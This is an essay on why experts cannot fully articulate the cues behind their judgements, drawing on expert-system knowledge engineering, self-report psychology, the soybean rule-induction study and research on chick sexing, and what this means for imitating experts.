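# Why experts cannot articulate the cues their decisions depend on, and what that means for imitating them

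## What experts can and cannot report, and how the problem arose in expert systems

Skilled people often judge a situation correctly but give an incomplete account of how they did it. In the 1970s, a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco could name a patient's disease, its type and its severity from breathing measurements. Engineers at Stanford University wanted a computer program, PUFF, to do the same, so they went through 100 carefully chosen cases with the physiologist and wrote the reasoning down as rules, which no medical textbook contained. When they ran the rules on further cases, some diagnoses were wrong, even though each followed logically from the rules. The rules lacked knowledge that the physiologist used every day. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the physiologist was surprised, and at times frustrated, by these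 gaps.

A *cue* is a feature of a situation that changes what the expert decides, whether or not the expert knows it. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person has not put, or cannot put, into words. Much of the argument over expertise is about whether the expert has not or cannot do so in a given case. *Knowledge elicitation* is any procedure for getting an expert's knowledge into a form that others or a machine can use, such as an interview or a commentary spoken during the work. Anyone who wants to imitate an expert needs the expert's cues, and if the expert cannot supply them, the imitator has to find them some other way or do without.

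### Expert systems and the bottleneck

PUFF was an expert system, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solving problems. Such programs usually stored this knowledge as if-then rules. One of PUFF's 55 rules recorded "strongly suggestive" evidence of emphysema, with a weight of 0.9 out of 1, if four conditions held: the patient's airway obstruction was at least mild; the lungs' defect in passing gas to the blood was at least mild; total lung capacity was at least 110 percent of the predicted value; and the share of air left in the lungs after breathing out exceeded the prediction by at least 10 points. A separate component, the inference engine, started from a possible diagnosis and searched backwards for rules that would establish it, then for measurements that would satisfy those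 rules.

The engineers took this engine from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing infections, after removing MYCIN's medical rules. They could reuse the engine in other specialities, but each new speciality needed its own rules, which had to come from a specialist.

Feigenbaum drew two lessons from a decade of such projects. First, a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. Second, much of that knowledge is private to the expert, who is unable rather than unwilling to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." As evidence, he pointed to doctoral students and medical interns, who still spend years working beside masters. He argued that they wouldn't need to if textbooks held what the masters know. He called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs. But he thought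 a second person, the "knowledge engineer", could uncover the private knowledge by interviewing the expert and patiently analyzing many specific problems, and then write the rules.

The term spread through *Building Expert Systems* (1983), a book edited by Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat. Schmalhofer, in *Relations between Knowledge Engineering and Cognitive Science*, traces it to a chapter in that book by Buchanan and colleagues. Shaw and Gaines (1996) reproduce the passage in *Requirements Acquisition*, and it gives rather different reasons from Feigenbaum's. The engineer knows far less about the field than the expert does, so the two misunderstand each other. The vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is often inadequate for solving real problems. The expert also needs help to structure the knowledge and define its concepts. These communication difficulties would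 arise even if the expert had perfect insight into every decision.

Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, adds that experts seldom have to explain themselves to outsiders. Conversation between colleagues and most teaching rely on many shared concepts, whereas a program starts with none. She observes that experts put some of their knowledge into words only when someone asks about it explicitly or when they are doing that part of the work. She also reports that in the commercial projects of the 1980s, companies often meant the program to replace the expert, at least in part. Some experts were therefore probably unwilling, as well as unable, to explain what they knew.

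The bottleneck was worse in some projects than in others. PUFF reached its first working state after less than 50 hours with the physiologist. On 150 fresh cases it agreed with the physiologist between about 90 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers counted a match in severity. *Expert Systems Without Computers* (Doyle, 1984) describes a 1980 workshop at which two "mystery" experts arrived having already documented their own expertise thoroughly, and competing teams turned the documents into working prototypes in a couple of days. Doyle concedes that the two may have been unusually motivated, but doubts that they were unusually able to explain themselves. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, which D'Agapeyeff wrote from a company that built such systems, proposed that elicitation may be relatively simple,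 rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A later industrial case fits the easy end of that range. *Knowledge Science and Technology*, by Gaines, quotes an account of a fermentation plant at the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system reached the same conclusions as a specialist and saved him 40 hours a month. In uncertain cases, it paged him or an assistant.

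Shaw and Gaines raise a deeper objection. They think it is misleading to describe the engineer's work as "transfer", in which rules are carried from the expert's head to the machine. In their view, the engineer and the expert build a model of the skill together, and what comes out of the interviews may not have existed in the expert's mind beforehand. On that view, an expert's rule is a well-informed observer's hypothesis about the expert's behaviour, and it can be useful even if it is false.

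### What a psychologist found among photo interpreters

Robert Hoffman, an experimental psychologist, spent the summer of 1983 at a United States Army laboratory studying people who inferred rock, soil, water and land use from stereo pairs of aerial photographs. In Hoffman (1984), *Methodological Preliminaries to the Development of an Expert System for Aerial Photo Interpretation*, he attributes the difficulty of eliciting experts' knowledge to the ordinary effects of learning. Perception becomes rapid and automatic with practice, and experts may then use perceptual knowledge without being aware of it. Experts can therefore learn about their own knowledge by being questioned.

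The interpreters' manuals gave them a vocabulary of shape, size, shadow, spatial pattern, grey tone, texture and the location of objects relative to one another. A novice could learn this list and still miss what the expert saw. Both could see and measure a lake, but the expert also related it to the bedrock. If more streams entered the lake on one side than on the other, the rock beneath might be tilted. One interpreter looked at a photograph and predicted which bacterial infections troops would be likely to catch there, based on the climate and the pattern of ponds and vegetation.

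Hoffman noticed that the standard working procedure produced extensive records of what interpreters had identified but few of how they had reasoned, so an engineer who collected only the finished maps would have missed most of what he was after. Hoffman compared the procedure with three other methods: structured interviews built around detailed interpretation keys, a "limited information task" in which the expert worked without the usual maps and background, and "tough cases" that the expert found hard. The methods yielded different amounts and kinds of information. In a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*, "The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology", he argued more generally that elicitation should be treated as a problem of experimental design. Experts do routine work too smoothly to reveal their reasoning, so the investigator should choose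 tasks that disrupt the routine and compare methods by what they yield for the time spent.

### Why a cue goes unreported

These accounts contain several explanations for an expert's silence, and they call for different remedies.

- Practice has made the step automatic. The expert once attended to the cue, perhaps even recited a rule about it, and no longer needs to. Slowing the task down or making it harder may bring the step back into attention.
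- The cue is perceptual and has no word. The expert sees or hears it and could point to an instance, but the language offers only something vague such as "texture". Here examples may succeed where definitions fail.
- The influence was never conscious. The cue altered the decision without the expert noticing it at any stage, so there is nothing to remember. An investigator has to work from the decisions themselves, for instance by rule induction, in which a program derives decision rules from cases that an expert has already decided.
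- Nobody asked, or the expert assumed the listener knew. The knowledge is available and a good question will fetch it, though the questioner may not know enough to ask.
- The knowledge belongs to a group. No single member holds all of it, or it consists of customs that shift as the group does. An interview with one person recovers that person's share at best.

An expert's account of a decision can be incomplete for several reasons at once. An interpreter may read a slope automatically, from a texture that has no name, and not mention the season because everyone in the office knows it.

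Michael Polanyi, the philosopher most often cited on the subject, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was the human face. People can pick out a face they know from a thousand, or even a million, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi's explanation is that a person attends *from* the particular features *to* the face as a whole. The person relies on the features without focusing on them, and knows them only through the face they make up. On this account, the problem is more than a difficulty in describing the features, because someone who inspects the nose or the mouth is no longer doing what they did when they recognised the face.

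Polanyi himself mentioned an exception. The police had begun to offer witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness and so communicate much of what he had been unable to describe. Polanyi held that this only moved the problem, since the witness still could not say how he matched a picture to his memory. But the assembled face may well be enough for the police to find the suspect. Similarly, an imitator needs the cue, but can often do without a theory of how the expert detects it.

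The sociologist Harry Collins thought that writers after Polanyi had used one term for too many things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what prevents people from stating it. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but goes unstated because people keep secrets, misjudge what the listener lacks, or do not realise that a detail matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but no rider could apply the equations quickly enough to stay up. Collins treats this as a human limit, and a machine that calculated faster could use the equations directly. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding the same bicycle through traffic requires a sense of what other road users will expect and tolerate, which differs between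 cities and changes over time. Collins believes that people acquire this knowledge only by taking part in the society, and that nobody knows how to describe it fully or build a machine that has it.

Collins's earlier fieldwork shows how much relational tacit knowledge alone can hold back an imitator. In a 1974 study of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, he found none that had succeeded from published articles alone. The builders needed contact with people who already had a working laser. The articles left out some ordinary details, such as how short a certain electrical lead had to be, and for a time even successful builders did not know that the length mattered.

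His division only partly matches the five causes. The unasked question is relational, the automatic step is largely somatic, and a group's knowledge is collective. A perceptual cue that the expert has no word for could be relational or somatic, depending on whether someone else can supply the word. The influence that was never conscious fits least well, because it may be a bias rather than knowledge. Laboratory psychologists have mostly studied influences of that sort.

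### How far people can report their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson assembled the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study the experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone, when asked directly, denied that it might have had an effect.

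The paper also describes an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. It is closer to skilled work because the hidden influence helped people solve a problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. Maier wanted people to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, he walked past and casually set a cord in motion. People typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked immediately afterward how they got the idea, they said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

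Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible under widely shared theories. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which students read a job applicant's file, rated her, and then said how much particular details had affected their ratings. For most ratings, these reports were poor guides to the details' real effects, but they resembled the guesses of other students who had not seen the file about how such details would affect them.

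This finding may not apply to experts, since the shoppers had no special skill at judging stockings and position told them nothing about quality. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in a 1978 reply that many of the studies also set an unfair test, because the experimenter could see an effect by comparing groups, while each participant had met only one condition and had nothing to compare. That is a fair objection to the strong conclusion, but the practical hazard remains because the shoppers gave reasons instead of answering "I don't know". The stockings were identical, so a knowledge engineer who wrote those reasons down would have recorded rules based on differences that did not exist.

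Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent studied something nearer to a skill in *On the Relationship Between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). Participants ran a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they chose the number of workers, saw the output, and tried to reach and hold a target of 9,000 tons. With the workforce *W* counted in hundreds and output *P* in thousands of tons, the program calculated

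P(now) = 2 × W − P(previous) + a random −1, 0 or +1.

The factory is hard to understand because its output depends partly on the previous output. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Ignoring the random term, output rises to 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000, then returns to 12,000. Because the same action raises output on one trial and lowers it on the next, a person who looks only for the right number of workers will not find it.

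Practice made people significantly better at controlling the factory but had no effect on their ability to answer questions about how it behaved. The best controllers did not give the best answers either. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control. Instruction improved control only when Berry and Broadbent also required people to talk aloud while doing the task. This matters to an imitator as much as to the expert, because someone given a correct explanation may still be unable to act on it.

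Later work narrows the finding. In *Insight Without Awareness* (1989), William Stanley and colleagues asked practised participants to write instructions for newcomers. The instructions eventually helped, but the practised participants' own control improved well before their advice did. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people who had learned to control the sugar factory did best in situations they had already met, as if they were recalling an earlier move. If so, many of the participants had no general rule to report, and it might have been better to ask them, "What did you do last time it looked like this?"

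K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) had already proposed a theory of when such questions work. People can accurately report information while they are attending to it and it is in short-term memory. If they simply speak their thoughts during a task, the talking may slow them down but should not change how they do it. A report given immediately afterwards can still draw on fresh memory. Reports become less reliable when people are questioned late, about their behaviour in general instead of one occasion, or about *why* they did something. Such questions encourage people to infer an answer, and much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from them.

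The theory also predicts that even the best question will fail to elicit some cues. When a person recognises something familiar, only the result enters attention, not the features that produced it. As a skill becomes automatic, intermediate steps that a beginner would hold in mind also drop out of attention. So an expert thinking aloud can report truthfully and still list fewer steps than a novice. The physiologist could report "this is emphysema" and the measurements consciously consulted, but might be unable to say what made the curve on the chart look wrong.

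In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether careful questioning can help people report more about how they made a choice. They used a procedure from Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then covertly handed them the rejected face and asked them to explain their choice. In about 80 percent of cases, people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. Petitmengin's team repeated the procedure, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided the participant through describing how they had made that choice. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80 percent of cases.

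The improvement is large, but spotting the wrong photograph is a narrower ability than naming one's cues. A person who has dwelt on a choice may remember the chosen face better, and so spot the wrong photograph without knowing what made the right one attractive. The interview also follows the recommendations of Ericsson and Simon's theory, since it covers one recent event and asks how it went before asking for any justification. Interviewers of working professionals had followed similar rules since the 1980s in cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations used to identify the cues, goals and judgements behind skilled work.

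## Soybean diseases: rules that experts wrote against rules induced from their diagnoses

An engineer can ask an expert for decisions and have a program find the rules behind them, rather than asking the expert for reasons. In the 1980s, supporters of this method, called rule induction, hoped it would relieve the bottleneck in building expert systems. Much of their evidence came from the University of Illinois, where the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski worked with plant pathologists on PLANT/ds, an expert system for soybean diseases.

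PLANT/ds had two sets of rules. The researchers wrote one set by putting pathologists' descriptions of how they made a diagnosis into a formal notation. A program induced the other set from diagnoses that pathologists had made. Michalski and R. L. Chilausky compared the two sets in their 1980 paper, *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*.

### One list of descriptors, two sets of rules

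*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes a system that covered 17 common diseases. The team first drew up 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the stem, and gave each a fixed set of possible values. They wanted growers to use the system, so they chose features that someone without training in plant pathology could report reliably and without a microscope. They separated two values only if the difference might change a diagnosis. For example, leaves were either "normal" or "abnormal", and the system asked about spots, halos or mildew only if they were abnormal.

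The pathologists needed the more elaborate notation to describe the diseases. They treated some symptoms as crucial to a diagnosis and others as merely confirming it, and some symptoms mattered only at certain times of year. The notation also allowed for degrees, so if a disease was most likely in August and a little less likely in July, a rule could give August a value of 1 and July 0.8.

The induced rules were plainer than the experts' rules. The 1980 comparison derived them from 290 diagnosed cases of 15 diseases, nine of which had only ten cases each. The program, AQ11, started from one case of a disease and looked for a combination of descriptor values that fitted that case and no case of a different disease, preferring combinations that also fitted other cases of the same disease. It then set aside the cases it had covered and repeated the search on the rest, adding an alternative to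 the rule each round. The published rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, one with eight conditions and one with three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size.

### Scoring a case of mildew

A plant in a field seldom fits a rule exactly, so PLANT/ds gave each disease a score from 0 to 1 for how well its rule matched. In the pathologists' rules, a condition usually scored 1 if the case met it and 0 if it didn't. The program averaged the crucial conditions and the confirmatory conditions separately, then combined them:

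score = 0.8 × (average of crucial conditions) + 0.2 × (average of confirmatory conditions)

It discarded any disease that scored below 0.65, made the highest scorer its first choice, and listed any other disease within 0.2 of that score as an alternative. The score measured fit, not the probability that the plant had the disease.

Michalski and colleagues work through a case in August, when rainfall and temperature are normal and the damage covers whole fields. The stem is normal, but the leaves are dropping early and have mildew on their upper surface and spots without yellow halos.

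The rule for powdery mildew has three crucial conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on the upper leaf surface. All three hold, so their average is 1. The rule also has two confirmatory conditions: the temperature is at least normal, and the rainfall is below normal. Only the temperature condition holds, so their average is 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

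The rule for downy mildew is longer, and the case meets every crucial condition except mildew on the *lower* leaf surface. One condition requires abnormal, mouldy seeds, but only in September or October, so in August the program counts it as met. The published calculation averages seven values, six of them 1, and gets 0.86. Of the two confirmatory conditions, early leaf drop is present and malformed leaves are not. The score is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79. (The printed rule in fact has eight crucial conditions, which would make it 0.80.)

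PLANT/ds would therefore list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew had been on the underside of the leaves, downy mildew would have scored 0.9 and powdery mildew 0.64, just below the cut-off.

For the induced rules, the program averaged the scores of the conditions within each alternative. If two alternatives scored *a* and *b*, the disease scored *a* + *b* − *ab*. The cut-off was 0.8.

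### The test on 340 cases

Michalski and colleagues ran both sets of rules on 340 cases with known diagnoses.

| | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Alternative diagnoses per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the right disease first almost 26 percentage points more often than the pathologists' rules did. The gap shrinks to about 3 points in the second row, because there a diagnosis counts as a success if the right disease is anywhere on the list, and the lists averaged nearly three diseases. The pathologists' rules listed the right disease but did not put it first for roughly 85 plants, about a quarter of the cases, compared with about eight plants for the induced rules.

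The rules' first choice is a better measure than a short list of how well they imitate a pathologist, because the pathologist settled on one diagnosis for each plant. A short list may still be useful to a grower who can have the plant checked.

### Good examples without good rules

In *Some comments on rule induction* (1987), Ivan Bratko and Donald Michie drew a general lesson from the soybean work, calling it "a regular empirical finding" that experts who cannot state good rules can still supply good examples. They quoted different figures, 83 percent for the expert's own rules and over 99 percent for the induced ones, and credited them to an earlier soybean experiment by Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (1976). Michie declared that he was a director of the company behind Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program.

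They were answering Brian Bloomfield of the Open University. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield asked why we should assume that experts can choose an adequate set of examples if they cannot fully explain the basis of their skill. A random handful of cases won't do, because the examples have to cover the field. He also asked whether an induced rule states what the expert does or merely accounts for the expert's results. The shorter alternative in the rule for purple seed stain, for example, doesn't mention any discolouration of the seeds. It may be enough to separate purple seed stain from the other diseases in the training cases, but a pathologist would hardly recognise the disease that way, and the rule could fail on a disease that was not in those cases.

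In his rejoinder, *More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield accepted that induction might work better with certain experts or in certain fields, but denied that anyone had established a general rule. A specialist in chess endgames had told him of at least one case in which having to supply examples had proved "traumatic". Soybean disease suited induction because the diseases had agreed names and pathologists diagnosed plants as part of their ordinary work. The experiment is good evidence that examples can be enough under those conditions, but weaker evidence about fields where nobody is sure what a representative set of cases would contain.

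In a later study, *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) asked business students to grade 100 hypothetical lecturers based on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The students then tried to write rules that would reproduce the grades they had given. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes, but most of those who completed the rules needed more than an hour. Of the 39 students who gave grades, only 14 produced rules that satisfied them.

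For each of those 14 students, Ben-David and Mandel trained a neural network on 70 percent of the student's grades and used it to predict the rest. The network predicted more accurately than the student's own rules for all 14. Its average squared error was 0.32 on a five-point scale, against 1.27 for the rules. Even a simple regression equation averaged 0.53.

These were students, not experts, and they couldn't revise their rules after seeing them fail, as the builders of an expert system normally would. But hidden cues can't explain the result, since the students had all four qualities in front of them. They gave a poor account of how they had combined those qualities.

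### How much of the gap came from the pathologists

Part of the 26-point gap may come from the researchers' arithmetic. They assumed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the experiment and used the same pair for every disease. To combine conditions, they chose the average over the product and the minimum because it worked best in trials. They also set the cut-offs by trial, separately for each set of rules. If those trials included the 340 test cases, the published scores for both sets are probably a little too high.

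The mildew case shows how averaging could distort a pathologist's advice. Michalski and colleagues list mildew on the lower leaf surface among the important symptoms of downy mildew, and write that if any of these is absent, downy mildew is "probably not the problem." Yet the formula subtracted only about 0.11 for the missing symptom and kept downy mildew on the list. Taking the minimum would have cut the score to 0.1 or less, which is closer to the advice, but across all the cases the minimum did worse than the average. The 71.8 percent figure therefore depends on both the pathologists' descriptions and the researchers' way of scoring them.

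Ben-David and Mandel object to the 1980 comparison for a different reason. AQ11 already contained some background knowledge that the researchers had obtained from experts, so the study compared descriptions alone with examples plus some expert help. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the system handled incomplete data badly with either set of rules.

In 1990 and 1991 Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the published results against a public copy of the data. She scored some cases by hand with the pathologists' rules but could not reproduce the results, even for a straightforward rule such as the one for brown stem rot. The 1980 paper left some details of the scoring to another article, which she could not find. Bloedorn passed her letters and notes on to the archive that held the data (*Soybean data explanation*, 1992).

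In 144 cases, the data described a plant as having a normal stem but also as having lodged, meaning that it had fallen over. Edwards concluded that someone had probably reversed the codes for "yes" and "no". Removing this and other contradictions made surprisingly little difference to her analyses.

She also found two pathologists' rules that conflicted with the data. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, yet all ten public cases she checked had above-normal rainfall. In a second file, which she obtained from Michalski's group, only one of the 17 cases of the disease came from a dry period. The pathologist may have been wrong, or someone may have reversed the inequality when writing the rule down.

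The other conflict, over phyllosticta leaf spot, was harder to settle. The pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or lower. The public cases fitted the induced rule, but those in Michalski's second file fitted the pathologists' rule. Edwards couldn't tell which was correct. If the public file was wrong, the program had learned its error, while the pathologists, who had experience outside those records, had avoided it.

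Edwards's work casts doubt on the scores of the pathologists' rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence that learning from the examples succeeds is stronger. In their notes to the *Large Soybean Database*, Tan and Schlimmer (1988) record that a different learning program reached 97.1 percent with 290 training cases and 340 test cases. The notes also cite a paper on why this database is "highly predictable", so learning from examples may be harder in other fields.

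### What the program could not learn

The pathologists and the program worked from the same list of descriptors. People who knew the field had chosen which features of a diseased plant to record before the induction began. The program worked out which combinations of those features indicated which disease, and it did this better than the formalised descriptions did. The experiment is therefore evidence that experts can name their cues and still misjudge how the cues combine, but not that a program can discover a cue nobody has named.

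Bloomfield illustrated the difficulty with ten points on a graph, each labelled according to whether it lay on the line *y* = *x*. He gave Expert-Ease the two coordinates as separate attributes. It divided the graph into "yes" and "no" regions that fitted the ten points, but did not find the rule that the coordinates must be equal. Bratko and Michie replied that a rule can be no more powerful than the language used to describe the cases, and that hand-written rules have the same limitation. An attribute for "*x* equals *y*" would have solved the problem, but someone has to think of that attribute first.

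Induction can reveal that a descriptor is missing. If two cases have identical entries but different diagnoses, either one of the entries is wrong or the expert used something the record leaves out. Bratko and Michie counted this as a strength of the method. Bloomfield answered that finding the right descriptor, and not just one that separates the two cases, means asking the expert for reasons, which is the slow work induction was supposed to avoid.

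The public version of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Soybean (Large)* (1988), has 35 descriptors. They include hail, the crop's history in that field, and whether the leaf spots are larger or smaller than an eighth of an inch. They don't include the soybean variety, the soil type or the plant's smell. If a pathologist's diagnosis had depended on one of these, a program could have learned only from recorded features that happened to occur with it. Nobody reading the table would have known that a descriptor was missing unless two cases with matching entries had different diagnoses. Behavioural cloning, which trains a system to repeat the actions an expert took in recorded situations, is also limited to the features that were recorded.

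## Chick sexing: a visual cue that outsiders put into words

An expert who cannot describe a cue may still be able to point to it. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, because the males lay no eggs, eat costly feed and keep the females away from it. Male and female chicks look alike from the outside until features such as the comb appear about a month later. A professional chick sexer can sort 1,000 day-old birds an hour with over 98 percent accuracy by looking inside the vent, the opening under the tail. Philosophers and psychologists often cite this as a skill that its practitioners cannot explain. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) condensed part of it into instructions that a novice could read in about a minute.

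### How sexers worked and learned

The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and gently turns the vent outwards. This exposes the genital eminence, or "bead", which is about the size of a pinhead. The sexer looks at it under magnification and a bright light for about half a second, and has to be quick because opening the vent puts the chick at risk.

According to Oregon State University's *sexing chicks*, Kiyoshi Masui and two colleagues developed the method at the Chiba experiment station in Japan in 1924. A Japanese delegation demonstrated it in British Columbia in 1934, and schools for sexers opened that year in Washington State and in Petaluma, California.

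Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professional chick sexers who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having experts check the results. None remembered seeing even a simple diagram of the bead during training. They estimated that it took them about 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy. They put the time to reach their best accuracy, which averaged 99.4 percent, at more than three years of sorting roughly a million birds a year. These estimates are fairly credible, since hatcheries kept careful records and paid by the number of birds sorted correctly.

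The five could explain a good deal about their work. They knew that they were "reading the bead", although they also spoke of matching each bird to one of many "types". All of them described resisting the gambler's fallacy. If a tray produced far more females than males, they did not start calling the doubtful chicks male to even out the numbers. When in doubt, they sorted the whole tray again. But they had not given outsiders a usable description of the bead.

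### Circles on a picture

A 1969 psychology book reproduced 18 pictures of chick genitals, with the males in one column and the females in the other. Biederman studied them on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference, and nearly all the psychologists he asked had failed too. Knowing each chick's sex was not enough, because each picture showed several folds and swellings and he did not know which to compare.

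In 1984 a newspaper profile led the researchers to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched and interviewed him while he sorted several hundred more. Then they gave him the 18 pictures and asked him to circle the critical area in each one. Once they knew where to look, they compared the circled areas themselves and found that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

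The researchers described the cue at the location Carlson identified. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", but those words are little use to someone who doesn't know which part of the picture they refer to. "Pointy" also doesn't describe females whose beads are flat.

Biederman and Shiffrar argue that convexity is a good cue because it hardly depends on the viewer's position. A bump looks like a bump from almost any angle, but its apparent length changes. They give a similar rule for recognising tanks. Among the seven models they illustrate, those whose turrets have a completely curved back are Warsaw Pact tanks.

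Carlson's agreement was weak evidence by itself. Recognising a cue is easier than recalling it because the interviewer provides the words, but for the same reason an expert might accept a plausible description of a cue he doesn't use. The people who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected show how easily this can happen.

### One minute of instruction

To test the cue, the researchers showed the 18 pictures in mixed order to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. They told these novices that half the chicks were male and gave them no feedback on their answers.

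The novices at Santa Cruz then read a sheet that told them to find two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above them. The sheet said a male's swelling would be round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would be flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. It included two sketches of each sex. These novices then judged the same pictures in a different order, while 16 novices at Buffalo repeated the test without instructions.

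Novices averaged 60.5 percent correct before instruction and 84 percent after it. Novices who received no instruction fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent, so seeing the pictures a second time does not explain the improvement. The five professionals scored 72 percent.

The novices had not necessarily overtaken the professionals. T. H. Canfield, who first published the pictures in the early 1940s, had chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how often each type occurs, expected accuracy rose to 84.1 percent for the professionals and 89.8 percent for the instructed novices. The professionals never misjudged the most common types. With a live chick, they could also vary the pressure on the bead and watch its shape change, and most had reservations about working from still pictures.

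The novices also had the advantage of being tested on the same 18 pictures from which the researchers, knowing the sex of each chick, had derived the rule. A rule usually fits the examples it came from better than new ones, but the researchers knew of no other pictures to test it on.

### Making the same mistakes as an expert

A higher score alone cannot show that the novices had learned the professionals' cue, because different cues might work equally well. If two people each misjudge five of 18 pictures, they are probably looking at similar things if they miss the same five, but may be using different cues if they don't. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore calculated what share of each group judged each picture correctly, and correlated the groups' shares across the pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

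The correlation between the novices' results and the professionals' rose from .21 before instruction to .82 afterwards. The instructed novices' own first and second tests, a minute apart, correlated at .63, so their second results resembled the professionals' more closely than their own first results. For novices without instruction, the two tests correlated at .87, so they kept finding the same pictures hard.

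The novices' early mistakes suggest that most took a prominent bead as the sign of a male. Male beads are usually larger, but novices using this rule misjudged males with small beads and females with large, concave ones. The professionals' mistakes were different. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male, as we would expect if they judged by convexity.

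The correlations are imprecise because there were so few pictures. A standard 95 percent interval around .82 runs from about .57 to .93. When the researchers split the five professionals at random into two groups, the groups correlated at only .57, probably because an average of two or three people is unreliable. Even so, the rise from .21 to .82 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the rule left out

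In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. On those terms, a sexer had to be about 97.2 percent accurate to break even. One with 99.4 percent accuracy would earn $7.84 per thousand chicks. The instructed novices, who knew only the simple rule, would owe the hatchery almost $27 per thousand at their estimated accuracy of 89.8 percent.

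Much of the remaining skill seems to be knowing rare types. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that when the bead's shape is unclear, sexers compare the bird with remembered examples, and that the useful features differ between types. They propose an album of rare types with the critical features marked, which might shorten the years of learning, but they did not test one.

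The researchers also did not test the novices on live birds. They thought the novices were highly unlikely to match professionals at work, because the job also requires skilled hands. Vent sexing is still the main technique in commercial hatcheries for laying hens, according to *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations* (2026), and becoming an expert still takes years of hatchery experience.

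### Was the cue ever inexpressible?

Chick sexers interest philosophers because of reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a dependable process, even when the believer can give no reasons for it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one sexer as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Horsey argues that this is not unusual, since people identify a chair or a tiger just as quickly and cannot say how they do it. He rejects the idea that experts take in the whole without relying on separate features, partly because of experiments on reading. Skilled readers evidently turn letters into sounds without noticing, even though they feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. When experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose".

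Horsey argues that even if sexing works in the same way, people won't necessarily pick it up just by handling chicks. He cites evidence that people learn a regularity unconsciously only if they attend to the relevant feature, and nothing naturally draws a beginner's eye to the bead. Training directs their attention there, and they then learn the regularity through practice. The success of Carlson's circles fits this explanation, but the novices were applying a written rule to still pictures, so it is unclear whether they would have developed an expert's rapid recognition.

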